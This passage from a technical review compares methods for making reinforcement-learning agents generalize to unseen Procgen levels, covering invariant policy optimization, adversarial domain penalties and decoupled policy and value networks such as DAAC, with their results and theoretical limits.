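With 1,000 distractors or more, the advantage of invariant policy optimization is several times the spread between seeds, but with 100, overparameterization outperforms both versions of it. Training $\Phi$ helps in some columns and hurts in others, so Sonar and colleagues used the identity for $\Phi$ from then on.

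In the coloured-key task, the agent earns close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly and nothing if it fails. Both PPO and invariant policy optimization scored 0.94 on red and green keys. Grey keys were a hard test because the simulator represents colours as integers, and grey (5) is further from red (0) and green (1) than any other colour. On grey keys, over ten seeds, PPO scored 0.80 (standard deviation 0.12) and invariant policy optimization scored 0.85 (standard deviation 0.03). The means differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The smaller spread is better evidence for the method, since it suggests that fewer training runs produced a policy that does poorly on grey keys.

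The linear example does not explain this result well. Every key in a domain has the same colour, so colour cannot vary with the correct action within a domain, and there is no obvious reason why the two domains would push the weight on colour in opposite directions.

The door-opening results were the weakest. The robots trained with hinge frictions of 0 and 0.1 and were tested at frictions from 1.1 to 1.5. At 1.5, invariant policy optimization opened 81.0 percent of the doors and PPO 78.2 percent, with standard deviations of 12.6 and 13.7 points over five seeds. A difference of 2.8 points means little with so much variation. Invariant policy optimization was ahead at all five friction values, but these tests used the same trained robots, so they aren't independent. The robots' technique differed more clearly. All five robots trained with invariant policy optimization learned to hook the handle.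 Of the five trained with PPO, one learned to hook it, three pushed with the outside of the hook, and one mixed the two techniques.

In all three tasks, Sonar and colleagues halved the learning rate for their own method, from 0.001 to 0.0005, and reported no baseline at the lower rate. The averaged policy also contains a complete network for every domain, so in the key and door tasks it had twice as many parameters as the PPO agent. Some of the improvement could come from the lower learning rate or from averaging two networks. Testing PPO at the lower rate, and an average of two networks that both train on the pooled data, would help to separate these effects.

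### A perfect memorizer passes the test

A policy that earns the maximum possible return on every training level satisfies the constraint however the researcher groups the levels into domains, including when each level is its own domain. Its average return over any set of those levels is also the maximum, so no other policy can do better in any domain. It therefore maximizes the sum in the objective too. A lookup table from each level's first view to a memorized route and a general ability to solve mazes are equally good solutions to the whole problem, as long as both solve all the training levels.

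The game also cannot distinguish among policies that are optimal in every domain. Once the averaged policy earns the maximum return in every domain, changing one domain's network cannot increase that domain's return, so the game is in equilibrium.

On some games, PPO learns policies that are nearly optimal in every training domain without any invariance requirement. For example, the CoinRun agents with 100 training levels scored 99.4 out of 100 on them. If those levels had been split into two equal domains, the agents' average in each would have been at least 98.8, so an invariance constraint could have raised either average by at most 1.2 points. Yet the agents failed a third of the new levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) reports significant gaps between PPO's training and test performance in every Procgen game.

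Arjovsky and colleagues came to a related conclusion in the dialogue between two students that closes their paper. If some model in the class can make no errors, the best invariant predictor also makes none, and driving the training error to zero is a reasonable way to look for it. One of the students adds that this would take data from very many domains. In their digit experiment, however, a quarter of the labels were random, so a network that relied on colour or shape was bound to make errors, and the pattern of those errors differed between domains. Procgen levels contain no such noise, so a memorized route works every time.

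Linear control shows the same weakness. With 1,000 distractors, the agent computes each of its 20 action values from 1,020 weights. To be optimal in one domain, those weights must satisfy 20 linear equations, one for each number in the state. Ten domains give 200 equations for 1,020 unknowns, so infinitely many policies that use the distractors are optimal in all ten. The constraint therefore can't explain why invariant policy optimization did much better than gradient descent on this task. The cause must be some part of the training procedure, such as the alternating updates, the averaging or the lower learning rate.

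Training could also make a difference on Procgen before the agent has memorized its levels, when a cue may raise the return in one domain and lower it in another. The alternating updates could then weaken the agent's reliance on that cue. This phase may last for the whole run in a game such as Leaper, which PPO never learned to play well even on its training levels. But the effect would come from the training procedure, which the theorem about equilibria doesn't cover.

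### Criticisms and replies

Critics of invariant risk minimization have found further weaknesses, some in the idea itself and some only in the IRMv1 penalty. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape matches the label 90 percent of the time in every domain. The colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one training domain, 75 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test domain. They calculated the exact expected loss of three predictors.

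| Predictor | Loss in training domain 1 | Loss in training domain 2 | Loss in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization, full form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariant risk minimization, linear form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full form ignores colour and performs no worse for it in the test. The linear form, which IRMv1 approximates, uses colour even more than pooled training does. It checks only whether multiplying all predictions by some number would improve them, and in this example a predictor that depends on colour passes that check in both training domains because its errors happen to balance. Kamath and colleagues showed that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training domains.

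The game form avoids this problem. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that giving each domain its own predictor removes the restriction to linear predictors. Invariant policy optimization uses the game with neural networks, so the two-bit example is not direct evidence against it. However, the game was no more accurate than IRMv1 on the coloured digits. In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, the game with an identity representation reached 59.9 percent test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 62.8 percent, though the game varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against 9.6.

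Later work has also tried to address the lack of a nonlinear guarantee. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the original theorem holds only if both the representation and the predictor are linear, and proposes a causal method for the nonlinear case. Other variants combine invariant risk minimization with Bayesian inference, or with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the features can retain about the input. The bottleneck at least targets the right weakness for Procgen, since an agent that memorizes its training levels has to retain which level it is in.

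Another criticism, which matters more for generated levels, concerns overlap between domains. According to the summary by Kamath and colleagues, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a case in which the training domains barely overlap. The representation can then memorize the domains and come close to the best possible value of the IRMv1 objective, but in distant domains it does no better than pooled training. Kamath and colleagues also cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) that the method can have an advantage over pooled training only if the domains overlap substantially.

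The definition compares domains only where they share the same feature values. If the features identify the level, no two levels share a value, so there is nothing to compare. A flexible enough predictor can then treat each level separately and be optimal in all of them. This holds even when rewards are noisy and no policy can earn the maximum every time, so it extends the argument about the perfect memorizer. Domains would share feature values if the same layout appeared in several of them, but this isn't possible with ordinary Procgen seeds.

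Kamath and colleagues add that the method is extremely sensitive to sampling. A predictor that is invariant for the full distributions may not be invariant for finite samples drawn from them. An agent trained on 200 levels has a small sample by this standard, no matter how many steps it plays in each.

There is also a practical objection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote *Invariant Risk Minimization*, later compared methods for generalizing to new domains. According to Kamath and colleagues, the comparison showed that pooled training with current models and data augmentation matched the state of the art.

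### Other uses of the principle in control

Other researchers have applied invariance to different parts of the control problem. One approach, called model-irrelevance state abstraction, groups observations into abstract states that predict the same rewards and next abstract states in every domain. According to Sonar and colleagues, the agent must learn models of the rewards and of how its environment changes, and standard reinforcement learning then produces the policy. They expected it to be easier to find only the causes of good actions. Risk extrapolation, another method they describe, trains a model to be robust to combinations of the training domains that go beyond simple mixtures. It improved agents whose observations included noisy copies of the true state.

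Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, applied the principle to imitation, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert without a reward. They also added the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation methods. On four simulated control tasks, the penalty generally did not help and made training less stable. Results were mixed on hospital records, where the task was to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. The penalty raised the accuracy of the simplest method from 78.3 to 79.1 percent but lowered that of the best one from 79.4 to 76.6 percent. The researchers' own method, which relies partly on an encoder that learns to make a domain classifier uncertain, reached 85.5 percent.

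Neither these experiments nor those of Sonar and colleagues used Procgen. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) compares its method with six others on all the Procgen games, but the six do not include invariant policy optimization, risk extrapolation or the state abstractions.

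## Penalties that hide the domain from the encoder

Invariant policy optimization sets a condition on the policy. An older approach from supervised learning sets one on the features: they should reveal nothing about the domain that an observation came from. Let $p_d(z)$ be the distribution of the feature vector $z$ over the observations that an agent collects in domain $d$. The features are invariant in this second sense if

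$$p_d(z) = p_{d'}(z)$$

for every $z$ and every pair of training domains $d$ and $d'$. No classifier can then do better than guess. If an agent spends equal time in front of four backgrounds, for example, even the best possible classifier names the right background only a quarter of the time.

Adversarial penalties pursue this condition by training the encoder against a domain classifier.

### Matched features and shared policies

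Neither kind of invariance implies the other. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). The input is a single number $x$, and the task is to answer yes or no. In domain 1, $x$ lies between −1 and 0, and the answer is yes above −0.5. In domain 2, $x$ lies between 1 and 2, and the answer is yes below 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain. So if the encoder passes $x$ on unchanged, this rule is optimal in both domains, as invariant policy optimization requires, but a domain classifier could always identify the domain from the sign of $x$.

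If the encoder adds 1 to $x$ in domain 1 and subtracts 1 in domain 2, the features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both domains, and the classifier can only guess which domain a feature came from. But the correct label for a feature of 0.8 is yes in domain 1 and no in domain 2. Any rule that predicts the label from the feature is right about each value in one domain and wrong about it in the other, so its error rates in the two domains add up to 100 percent.

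An agent that collected rewards in both domains would lose reward by using this second encoder, so training would discourage it. If the agent receives images but no rewards from domain 2, training has no such signal against the encoder. An encoder that outputs one constant vector also hides the domain perfectly, and only the reward part of the objective rules it out.

One weakness of the optimality condition is that it compares domains only at feature values they share, so it has no effect on an agent whose features identify the level. Matching the feature distributions removes this weakness, because domains with identical distributions share all their feature values.

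### The domain classifier and the reversed gradient

Li and colleagues added a domain classifier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past steps in a buffer and trains a critic to predict the return of each action. One training step of their method, domain adversarial reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. The encoder turns an image into a feature vector of 50 numbers.
2. The critic predicts the return from these numbers and an action. Its squared error is the critic loss $L_Q$.
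3. The classifier passes the same 50 numbers through a hidden layer of 100 units and outputs a probability for each of the four training backgrounds. Its loss is $L_D = -\ln P_D(d \mid z)$, where $d$ is the correct background.
4. The algorithm changes the critic to reduce $L_Q$ and the classifier to reduce $L_D$. It changes the encoder to reduce $L_Q$ but increase $L_D$.

The classifier loss is 0.11 if the correct background gets a probability of 0.9, and 1.39 if all four backgrounds get 0.25.

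The fourth step uses a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced for image classifiers. The layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. When the network makes a prediction, the layer passes the features on unchanged. When the training signal travels back from the classifier to the encoder, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the encoder's weights $\theta_E$ change by

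$$\Delta\theta_E = -\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial \theta_E} - \beta\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \theta_E}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the classifier loss relative to the critic loss. Suppose one of the 50 features is high in front of a striped background and low elsewhere. The classifier learns to use it, and the reversed signal then lowers the feature on striped images and raises it on the others until it no longer separates them. If the critic needs that feature to predict the return, $L_Q$ pulls the other way, and the outcome depends on $\beta\lambda$.

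At the start of training the classifier's signal is mostly noise, so Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually:

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first million steps. The weight reaches 0.46 after 100,000 steps, 0.76 after 200,000 and 0.99 after 500,000, so the penalty is close to full strength for the second half of that period.

The policy uses the same features, but its loss does not train the encoder. The information the encoder keeps in this method therefore depends on what helps predict the return.

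### Results with four backgrounds

Li and colleagues trained agents on their four movement tasks with three random seeds each. The still images behind the robots differed in colour and line shape. On the two new backgrounds, the method outperformed soft actor-critic with random cropping (the same algorithm without the classifier) on all four tasks. It also outperformed DrQ, which averages value estimates over altered copies of the image. In some cases the return on the training backgrounds rose too. The paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

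The researchers then tested the same agents on six moving backgrounds, including natural videos, bouncing coloured balls and driving footage. On Cheetah Run, soft actor-critic's return fell by 74.1 percent in the test environment whose features were furthest from those of the training backgrounds. With the classifier, the return fell by 23.5 percent in the furthest environment. Each agent has its own feature space, so the two figures may come from different videos.

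Li and colleagues also plotted the features in two dimensions, placing similar vectors close together. Features from different backgrounds formed separate groups without the classifier, but not with it. A two-dimensional plot can miss differences that a network would detect in 50 dimensions, so training a new classifier on the finished features would have been a stricter check.

These tasks suit the method well because the encoder can discard the background without losing any information the robot needs to decide how to move. The experiments did not include Procgen or PPO.

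### Wasserstein domain confusion

Roy and Konidaris used PPO and Procgen, and they replaced the domain classifier with a measure of distance. A classifier's success is a poor measure of how far apart two groups of features are. Suppose every source image has a feature of 0 and every target image has a feature of 3. A classifier can separate them perfectly, and it still can after the encoder moves the target features to 0.1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that the features in one group must move for their distribution to match the other group's. In this example, it falls steadily from 3 to 0.1 as the groups approach each other, so the encoder gets a useful signal throughout.

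To estimate the distance, a network $f$ gives each feature vector a score. Roy and Konidaris call this network the critic, but it does not predict rewards. If $h$ is the encoder, the estimate is

$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{source}}\big[f(h(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{target}}\big[f(h(x))\big].$$

The scoring network $f$ is trained to maximize $W$. The algorithm clips the weights of $f$ to a fixed range, because otherwise the network could increase $W$ without limit by scaling up its scores. The agent minimizes the PPO loss plus $\lambda W$, which moves the two groups of features towards each other. The scoring network has eight layers of 512 units and makes five updates for every update of the agent.

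The method needs target images throughout training, so researchers have to know in advance what the test will look like. Li and colleagues' agents, by contrast, first saw the test backgrounds during testing. Because the method uses no rewards from the target domain, it can also fail as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the encoder matches situations that call for opposite answers.

Roy and Konidaris compared their method with three others on their modified Procgen games, where the two domains differ only in appearance. The first was plain PPO. The second was PPO with the feature-matching penalty of robust domain randomization, an earlier method that reduces the Euclidean distance between the features of different domains. The third, VR Goggles, translates each target image into the source domain's style before a trained PPO agent sees it. The table lists each method's return in the target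 domain.

| Game | Easy mode (5 trials) | Hard mode (3 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | Equal to PPO, ahead of feature matching | Equal to PPO |
| CoinRun | Ahead of PPO, equal to feature matching | Ahead of all three |
| Leaper | Ahead of all three | Equal to PPO |
| Plunder | Ahead of all three | Equal to PPO |
| Maze | Ahead of all three | Worse than PPO, ahead of the other two |
| The other 11 games | Ahead of all three | Ahead of all three |

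In Chaser and easy-mode CoinRun, all the methods did about as well in the target domain as in the source domain, so there was little for a penalty to improve. Maze also has few visual differences between domains, and its difficulty is in finding a route. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart with changing colours, VR Goggles did better than Wasserstein domain confusion.

Part of the advantage over PPO comes from additional training data. The PPO agent trained in a single source domain and saw no target images, so nothing in its training showed that the colours could change. In ordinary Procgen training, PPO sees many backgrounds. The comparison with feature matching is fairer because that method also used target images. The results are learning curves from three to five trials, and they cover only changes in appearance.

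### Penalties on paired observations

Some earlier penalties compare two observations of the same situation. In *Improving the Generalization of Visual Navigation Policies Using Invariance Regularization*, Aractingi, Dance and colleagues (2019) added a term to the training objective that encourages the policy to choose the same actions when the observation varies in ways that should not matter. In VizDoom, a three-dimensional game environment with hundreds of textures, this improved navigation in environments the agents had not seen in training. Such penalties need no adversary, because each pair of observations already shows which difference to ignore.

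Penalizing the distance between features requires paired images that show the same underlying state in different domains. According to Roy and Konidaris, reducing the Euclidean distance between features from unpaired images aligns observations of different underlying states and makes the features unreliable. Ordinary Procgen levels have different layouts, so their frames do not form natural pairs.

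### Levels that call for different actions

Matching the overall feature distributions requires no pairs, but it forces a policy to make errors when an action is right more often in one domain than in another. Suppose an agent has to choose between running and jumping, and jumping is right on 30 percent of the frames in level A and 10 percent in level B. If the features have the same distribution in both levels, any policy that acts on them must jump equally often in both. The table shows the lowest error rates possible under this constraint.

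| Share of frames on which the policy jumps | Error in level A, at least | Error in level B, at least | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 30% | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 40% | 10 points | 30 points | 40 points |

A policy that jumps on 20 percent of frames misses at least a third of the jumps that level A needs, and at least half of its jumps in level B are mistakes. In general, if the policy jumps on a share $q$ of the frames, its error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ satisfy

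$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |0.3 - q| + |q - 0.1| \;\ge\; 0.2.$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, for classifiers that must treat two groups of people alike. If the predictions are independent of group membership, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group for which the correct answer is yes). This holds whichever network or training method produces the features. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) adds that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference, which is 10 points in the example. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn invariant features and minimize the source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

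The bound applies to the share of frames in which the agent errs, which doesn't determine how much reward it loses. In many frames several actions are equally good, so an agent that jumps a little early on flat ground may lose nothing, while one that fails to jump at a pit loses the whole episode. Twenty points of error could therefore barely lower the agent's score or wipe out most of it, depending on which frames the mistakes occur in. The bound also disappears when the domains differ only in appearance and the agent meets the same mix of situations in each, because the right actions are then equally common across domains. This was roughly the case in the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Roy and Konidaris.

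**Weak penalties** are one reply. Zhao and Gordon proved that if the features match only approximately, the bound shrinks by the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two levels give to any set of feature vectors. With equal numbers of frames from both levels, the best possible classifier is right with probability

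$$\frac{1 + \text{total variation distance}}{2}.$$

A distance of 0.2 removes the bound in the example and corresponds to a classifier that identifies the level correctly 60 percent of the time. An encoder that passed on only the correct action would produce this distance. A classifier that guesses A for "jump" and B for "run" is right on 30 percent of the frames in level A and 90 percent of those in level B, an average of 60 percent. A penalty that pushed the classifier's accuracy down to 50 percent would therefore rule out the perfect policy, but one that stopped at 60 percent would allow it.

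Zhao and Gordon measured the harm from stronger penalties on census records, using a network that predicted whether a person earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. In the records, 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women earned that much, close to the figures in the jumping example. They trained an adversary to predict each person's sex from the network's features.

| Weight of the adversary | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in how often the network predicts yes |
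|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Up to a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the difference between the groups and added only 2 points to the errors. Raising the weight to 50 added another 6.5 points and barely reduced the difference further. The first increase in errors was small partly because the network made so many mistakes without an adversary that its errors already exceeded the lower bound. In a deterministic game, a good policy may make hardly any mistakes, so even a modest lower bound would rule it out.

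**Conditional alignment**, the other main reply, matches the features separately for each correct answer. In the jumping example, the frames that call for a jump should have the same feature distribution in both levels, and so should the frames that call for running. The two kinds of frame can stay in proportions of 30 to 70 in one level and 10 to 90 in the other, so the perfect policy remains available. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method for classifiers that adds a network for conditional alignment so it can handle domains with different base rates.

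An agent has no list of correct actions on which to condition the penalty. It could use its own actions, but many of those are wrong early in training, so the penalty would align frames that require different actions. Reweighting the data so that each action is equally common in every level would have the same problem.

None of these papers tests either reply on generated levels. Their theory and experiments concern classifiers, for which the correct answers are known. Raileanu and Fergus trained an adversary on ordinary Procgen levels, but it hides the order of steps within an episode, not the level, so it does not test the replies.

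### Memorizing behind hidden features

Equal base rates do not guarantee that the penalty helps. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) tested an adversary on a simple game in which a grey rectangle has to jump over a white one. The floor height and the position of the obstacle define 1,271 versions of the game. In each version, the jump succeeds from only one distance. The agent trained on six versions and was tested on the other 1,265.

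With ordinary training, the agent solved all six training versions but only 36 of the new ones, or 2.8 percent. The researchers then added a discriminator trained to identify the version from the agent's features, and trained the agent to make the discriminator's output as uncertain as possible. The agent still solved its training versions, and in plots of its features the six versions no longer formed separate clusters. But it did no better on the new versions than with ordinary training. Changing the size of the discriminator or connecting it to a different layer made no difference.

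The base-rate bound can't explain this failure, because every successful run covers the same distance and needs exactly one jump, so jumping is right equally often in every version. A more likely explanation is that the encoder can use the identity of a version and then discard it. Suppose it recognizes each of the six obstacles, looks up where the agent has to jump, and outputs only "jump" or "run". This output has the same distribution in all six versions, so the discriminator can't use it to tell them apart. An encoder that measures the distance to the obstacle could produce the same output, so the penalty would be the same for it as for the lookup table. An agent that has memorized its training levels can therefore satisfy the penalty perfectly, just as it can satisfy the optimality condition.

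Data augmentation did work. The researchers placed the game screen at random positions inside a larger black image, so the same jump appeared in many places. The agent then solved up to 1,263 of the 1,265 new versions. They point out that this enforces the right invariance by hand. A lookup table for 200 levels would demand more of the encoder than one for only six tasks, but PPO agents on Procgen routinely memorize 200 levels.

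### Adversaries for hundreds of levels

With 200 levels as domains, the classifier becomes harder to train. Li and colleagues' classifier would need 200 outputs instead of four, which raises the number of parameters in its last layer from 404 to 20,200, still small for a neural network. The shortage of current examples is more serious. If each of PPO's 64 parallel games stayed in one level between two rounds of learning, only about 55 of the 200 levels would appear on average. For the other 145, the classifier would have to rely on what it had learned from an earlier version of the encoder.

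Deng and colleagues studied how an adversarial penalty behaves as the number of domains grows and the last layer of the discriminator grows with it. They proved that the penalty approaches a limit. If the discriminator is flexible enough, this limit is lowest exactly when the features have the same distribution in every domain. But the theorem assumes that the training domains come from a finite collection and that each member eventually appears many times, a condition that two hundred seeds out of billions are far from meeting.

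Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Discriminative Feature Separation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, propose adversarial feature separation for games that consist of many generated levels. A simple adversary that a researcher could use in such games is a discriminator that judges whether two observations come from the same level. The answer is yes or no however many levels there are. A standard loss for such a judgement is

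$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln D(z, z') & \text{if both observations come from the same level,}\\ -\ln\big(1 - D(z, z')\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $D(z,z')$ is the estimated probability that the levels are the same. The encoder would train to make this judgement fail. The choice of pairs matters. If both observations come from randomly chosen levels, only one pair in 200 shares a level, and a discriminator that always answers "different" is right 99.5 percent of the time. A balanced sample avoids this. Same-level pairs should also come from different moments of play, since neighbouring frames resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the level, such as the agent's position.

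A same-level discriminator makes the task simpler, but perfect invariance means the same thing as before. Let there be $n$ equally common levels, with independent draws within each pair. If the discriminator can't do better than guess on a balanced sample, same-level pairs and different-level pairs have the same distribution. For a pair in which both feature vectors equal $z$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i(z)^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} p_i(z)\,p_j(z),$$

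which rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(z)^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(z)\Big)^2.$$

The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean only if all the $p_i(z)$ are equal, that is, if the features have the same distribution in every level. The objection about levels with 30 and 10 percent jumps therefore applies to this discriminator too, as does the problem with Maze, where Garcin and colleagues note that the agent cannot ignore the features that identify a level.

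A changing policy adds to the difficulty because it changes the images while the encoder and the classifier are still adapting to each other. In supervised learning, the images stay the same. Suppose an agent can finish level A but always dies near the start of level B. Only its frames from A include the end of the level, so a classifier can recognize A from features that record only how far the agent has come. The penalty would push the encoder to discard this information, even though it may be useful for play. Once the agent learns to finish B, the difference disappears, and the classifier has to find other cues. Soft actor-critic, unlike PPO, makes these changes more gradual by learning from a buffer of past steps, which held 100,000 steps in Li and colleagues' experiments.

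Adversarial training can also be unstable with only two domains, which is partly why Roy and Konidaris chose the Wasserstein distance. With gradient reversal, if the classifier quickly becomes almost perfect, its loss is close to zero and the encoder receives almost no signal. Li and colleagues therefore tried training the encoder to make the classifier assign nearly equal probabilities to all domains. This method scored slightly lower than gradient reversal on new backgrounds, and its results varied slightly more between runs. It took 30.3 seconds per training episode, compared with 23.4 for gradient reversal and 20.4 without an adversary.

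*Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* uses a relativistic loss, which depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the weakly and strongly altered versions of a frame. The paper cites earlier work in which this loss was faster and more stable than the standard one. Its discriminator distinguishes two kinds of image, and Li and colleagues' comparison used four backgrounds, so neither shows which loss would remain stable with 200 levels.

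## Separate networks for the policy and the value function

Adversarial penalties are meant to remove level-specific cues from the encoder. Separating the policy and value networks removes one reason the encoder learns these cues, which is that the value function needs them more than the policy does. This separation requires no domain labels, so researchers can use it on ordinary Procgen levels without deciding how to group them.

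### The argument from two Ninja levels

Raileanu and Fergus build their case on the two Ninja levels with black and blue backgrounds:

1. The opening views call for the same action, since the goal in Ninja is always to the right.
2. The values of the two views differ. The PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the values are about 9.76 and 9.51.
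3. The opening view does not show the end of the level. A critic can predict both values correctly only by recognizing the level, for example from its background.
4. PPO's objective includes the value loss, so a shared encoder does better if its features record the background. The policy uses the same features and may come to depend on the background too, which leads to mistakes in new levels.

For these two levels alone, the incentive in the last step is weak. A critic that can't tell them apart would predict about 9.64 for both and be wrong by only 0.13. The incentive is much stronger while the agent is still learning. If it reaches the goal in 90% of attempts at the short level and 20% at the long one, the values differ by almost 7 points.

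There is good evidence that PPO's critic recognizes levels. During a Ninja episode, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rises almost in a straight line, as the true value does, so the critic must have some information about how many steps remain. An agent trained on 10,000 levels shows no such trend. Raileanu and Fergus found the same contrast in CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents with more training levels scored higher on unseen levels but had a larger value loss at the end of training. They take this as support for their argument, since the agents that predict value most accurately generalize worst. But the number of levels could cause both trends. With 10,000 levels there is too much to memorize, so value predictions would get worse and the policy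 would generalize better even if neither affected the other.

The step from features to policy is the least certain, because a policy can ignore information in its features. To test it, Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels and made ten copies of each with different backgrounds. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, changing the background altered PPO's features more than those of their decoupled agents, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between the methods. Raileanu and Fergus consider this part of the test inconclusive because some Procgen actions are interchangeable. In Ninja, for instance, two actions move the agent to the right, so the probabilities can shift between them without changing its behaviour.

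### Splitting the network without a substitute

The simplest response is to give the policy and the value function separate networks and change nothing else. According to Raileanu and Fergus, this had been tried in the paper that introduced phasic policy gradient, a related algorithm. Separate networks performed far worse than a shared one even on the training levels, and they made no visible progress on many games.

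The policy term alone may be a poor training signal for an encoder that learns from images, because it is noisy and often close to zero. The value loss gives the encoder a numerical target for every observation, so the features improve faster. If this explanation is right, a separate policy network needs another target to replace the value.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a later study, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave PPO separate encoders without any substitute for the value loss, and its scores on Procgen improved on both training and unseen levels. Splitting the network doubles the number of encoder parameters, but the split agent also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. The earlier failure may therefore have been due to particular training settings.

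### Decoupled advantage actor-critic

Raileanu and Fergus chose the advantage as the substitute target. Their algorithm, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), has a policy network with parameters $\theta$ and a value network with parameters $\phi$. The policy network has one encoder and two outputs: the action probabilities and a prediction $A_\theta(s,a)$ of the advantage of action $a$. It maximizes

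$$J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta) = J_\pi(\theta) + \alpha_s S_\pi(\theta) - \alpha_a L_A(\theta), \qquad L_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat A_t)^2\big],$$

where $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped policy term and $S_\pi$ is the entropy bonus. The value network minimizes

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big], \qquad \hat V_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

The two networks are linked only through the advantage targets, which the algorithm computes from the value network's predictions:

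$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k, \qquad \lambda = 0.95,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the same one-step prediction error as in PPO.

Each round of training on Procgen has four steps:

1. The policy collects 16,384 steps of play, as in PPO.
2. The value network predicts the value of every observation, and the algorithm computes $\hat A_t$ and $\hat V_t$.
3. The policy network makes one pass over these steps to increase $J_{\text{DAAC}}$.
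4. The value network makes nine passes over the same steps to reduce $L_V$.

A shared network has to make the same number of passes over the data for both tasks, and PPO normally makes three. Raileanu and Fergus found that the value network benefits from reusing its data more often than the policy network does. They tried one, three and six passes for the policy and one, five and nine for the value function, so more than nine might have worked better. The weight $\alpha_a$ of the advantage loss was 0.25. The algorithm can also update the value network less often, such as once every 8 or 32 policy updates, but on Procgen updating it every round worked best.

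The two Ninja levels show why predicting the advantage depends less on recognizing the level than predicting the value does. Suppose the agent's policy is always to move right. If it stands still for the first step and then moves right, it reaches the goal one step later, so the advantage of standing still is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The advantage of moving right is zero in both. Almost all the variation in the advantage comes from the action, and recognizing the level would improve the prediction by only about 0.0003. The values of the two levels differ by 0.25, and predicting that difference requires recognizing the level.

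The estimates of trained agents largely matched this calculation. A PPO agent's estimated advantages for standing still were very similar in the two levels, and DAAC's predicted advantages showed no clear trend over an episode. DAAC's value network still tracked the number of steps remaining, as PPO's critic does, but the policy does not use that network's features.

### Two ablations and a missing comparison

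Raileanu and Fergus tested two variants of DAAC to find out which of its parts matter. Decoupled value actor-critic (DVAC) keeps the separate value network, but the extra output of its policy network predicts the value instead of the advantage. Advantage actor-critic (AAC) is PPO with an extra advantage output, and it uses one encoder for the policy, the value and the advantage.

| Method | Number of encoders | Value loss trains the policy's encoder | Advantage loss trains the policy's encoder |
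|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | Yes | No |
| AAC | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| DVAC | 2 | Yes | No |
| DAAC | 2 | No | Yes |
| Plain split | 2 | No | No |

Over five runs per game, DAAC scored higher than DVAC and AAC on most games, on both training and unseen levels, and about the same on CaveFlyer and Maze. The comparison with DVAC isolates the choice of target, because DVAC also has a separate critic that makes additional passes over the data. A more accurate critic therefore can't explain DAAC's lead over DVAC. Adding the advantage loss while the value loss still shapes the encoder, as in AAC, was not enough to match DAAC on most games.

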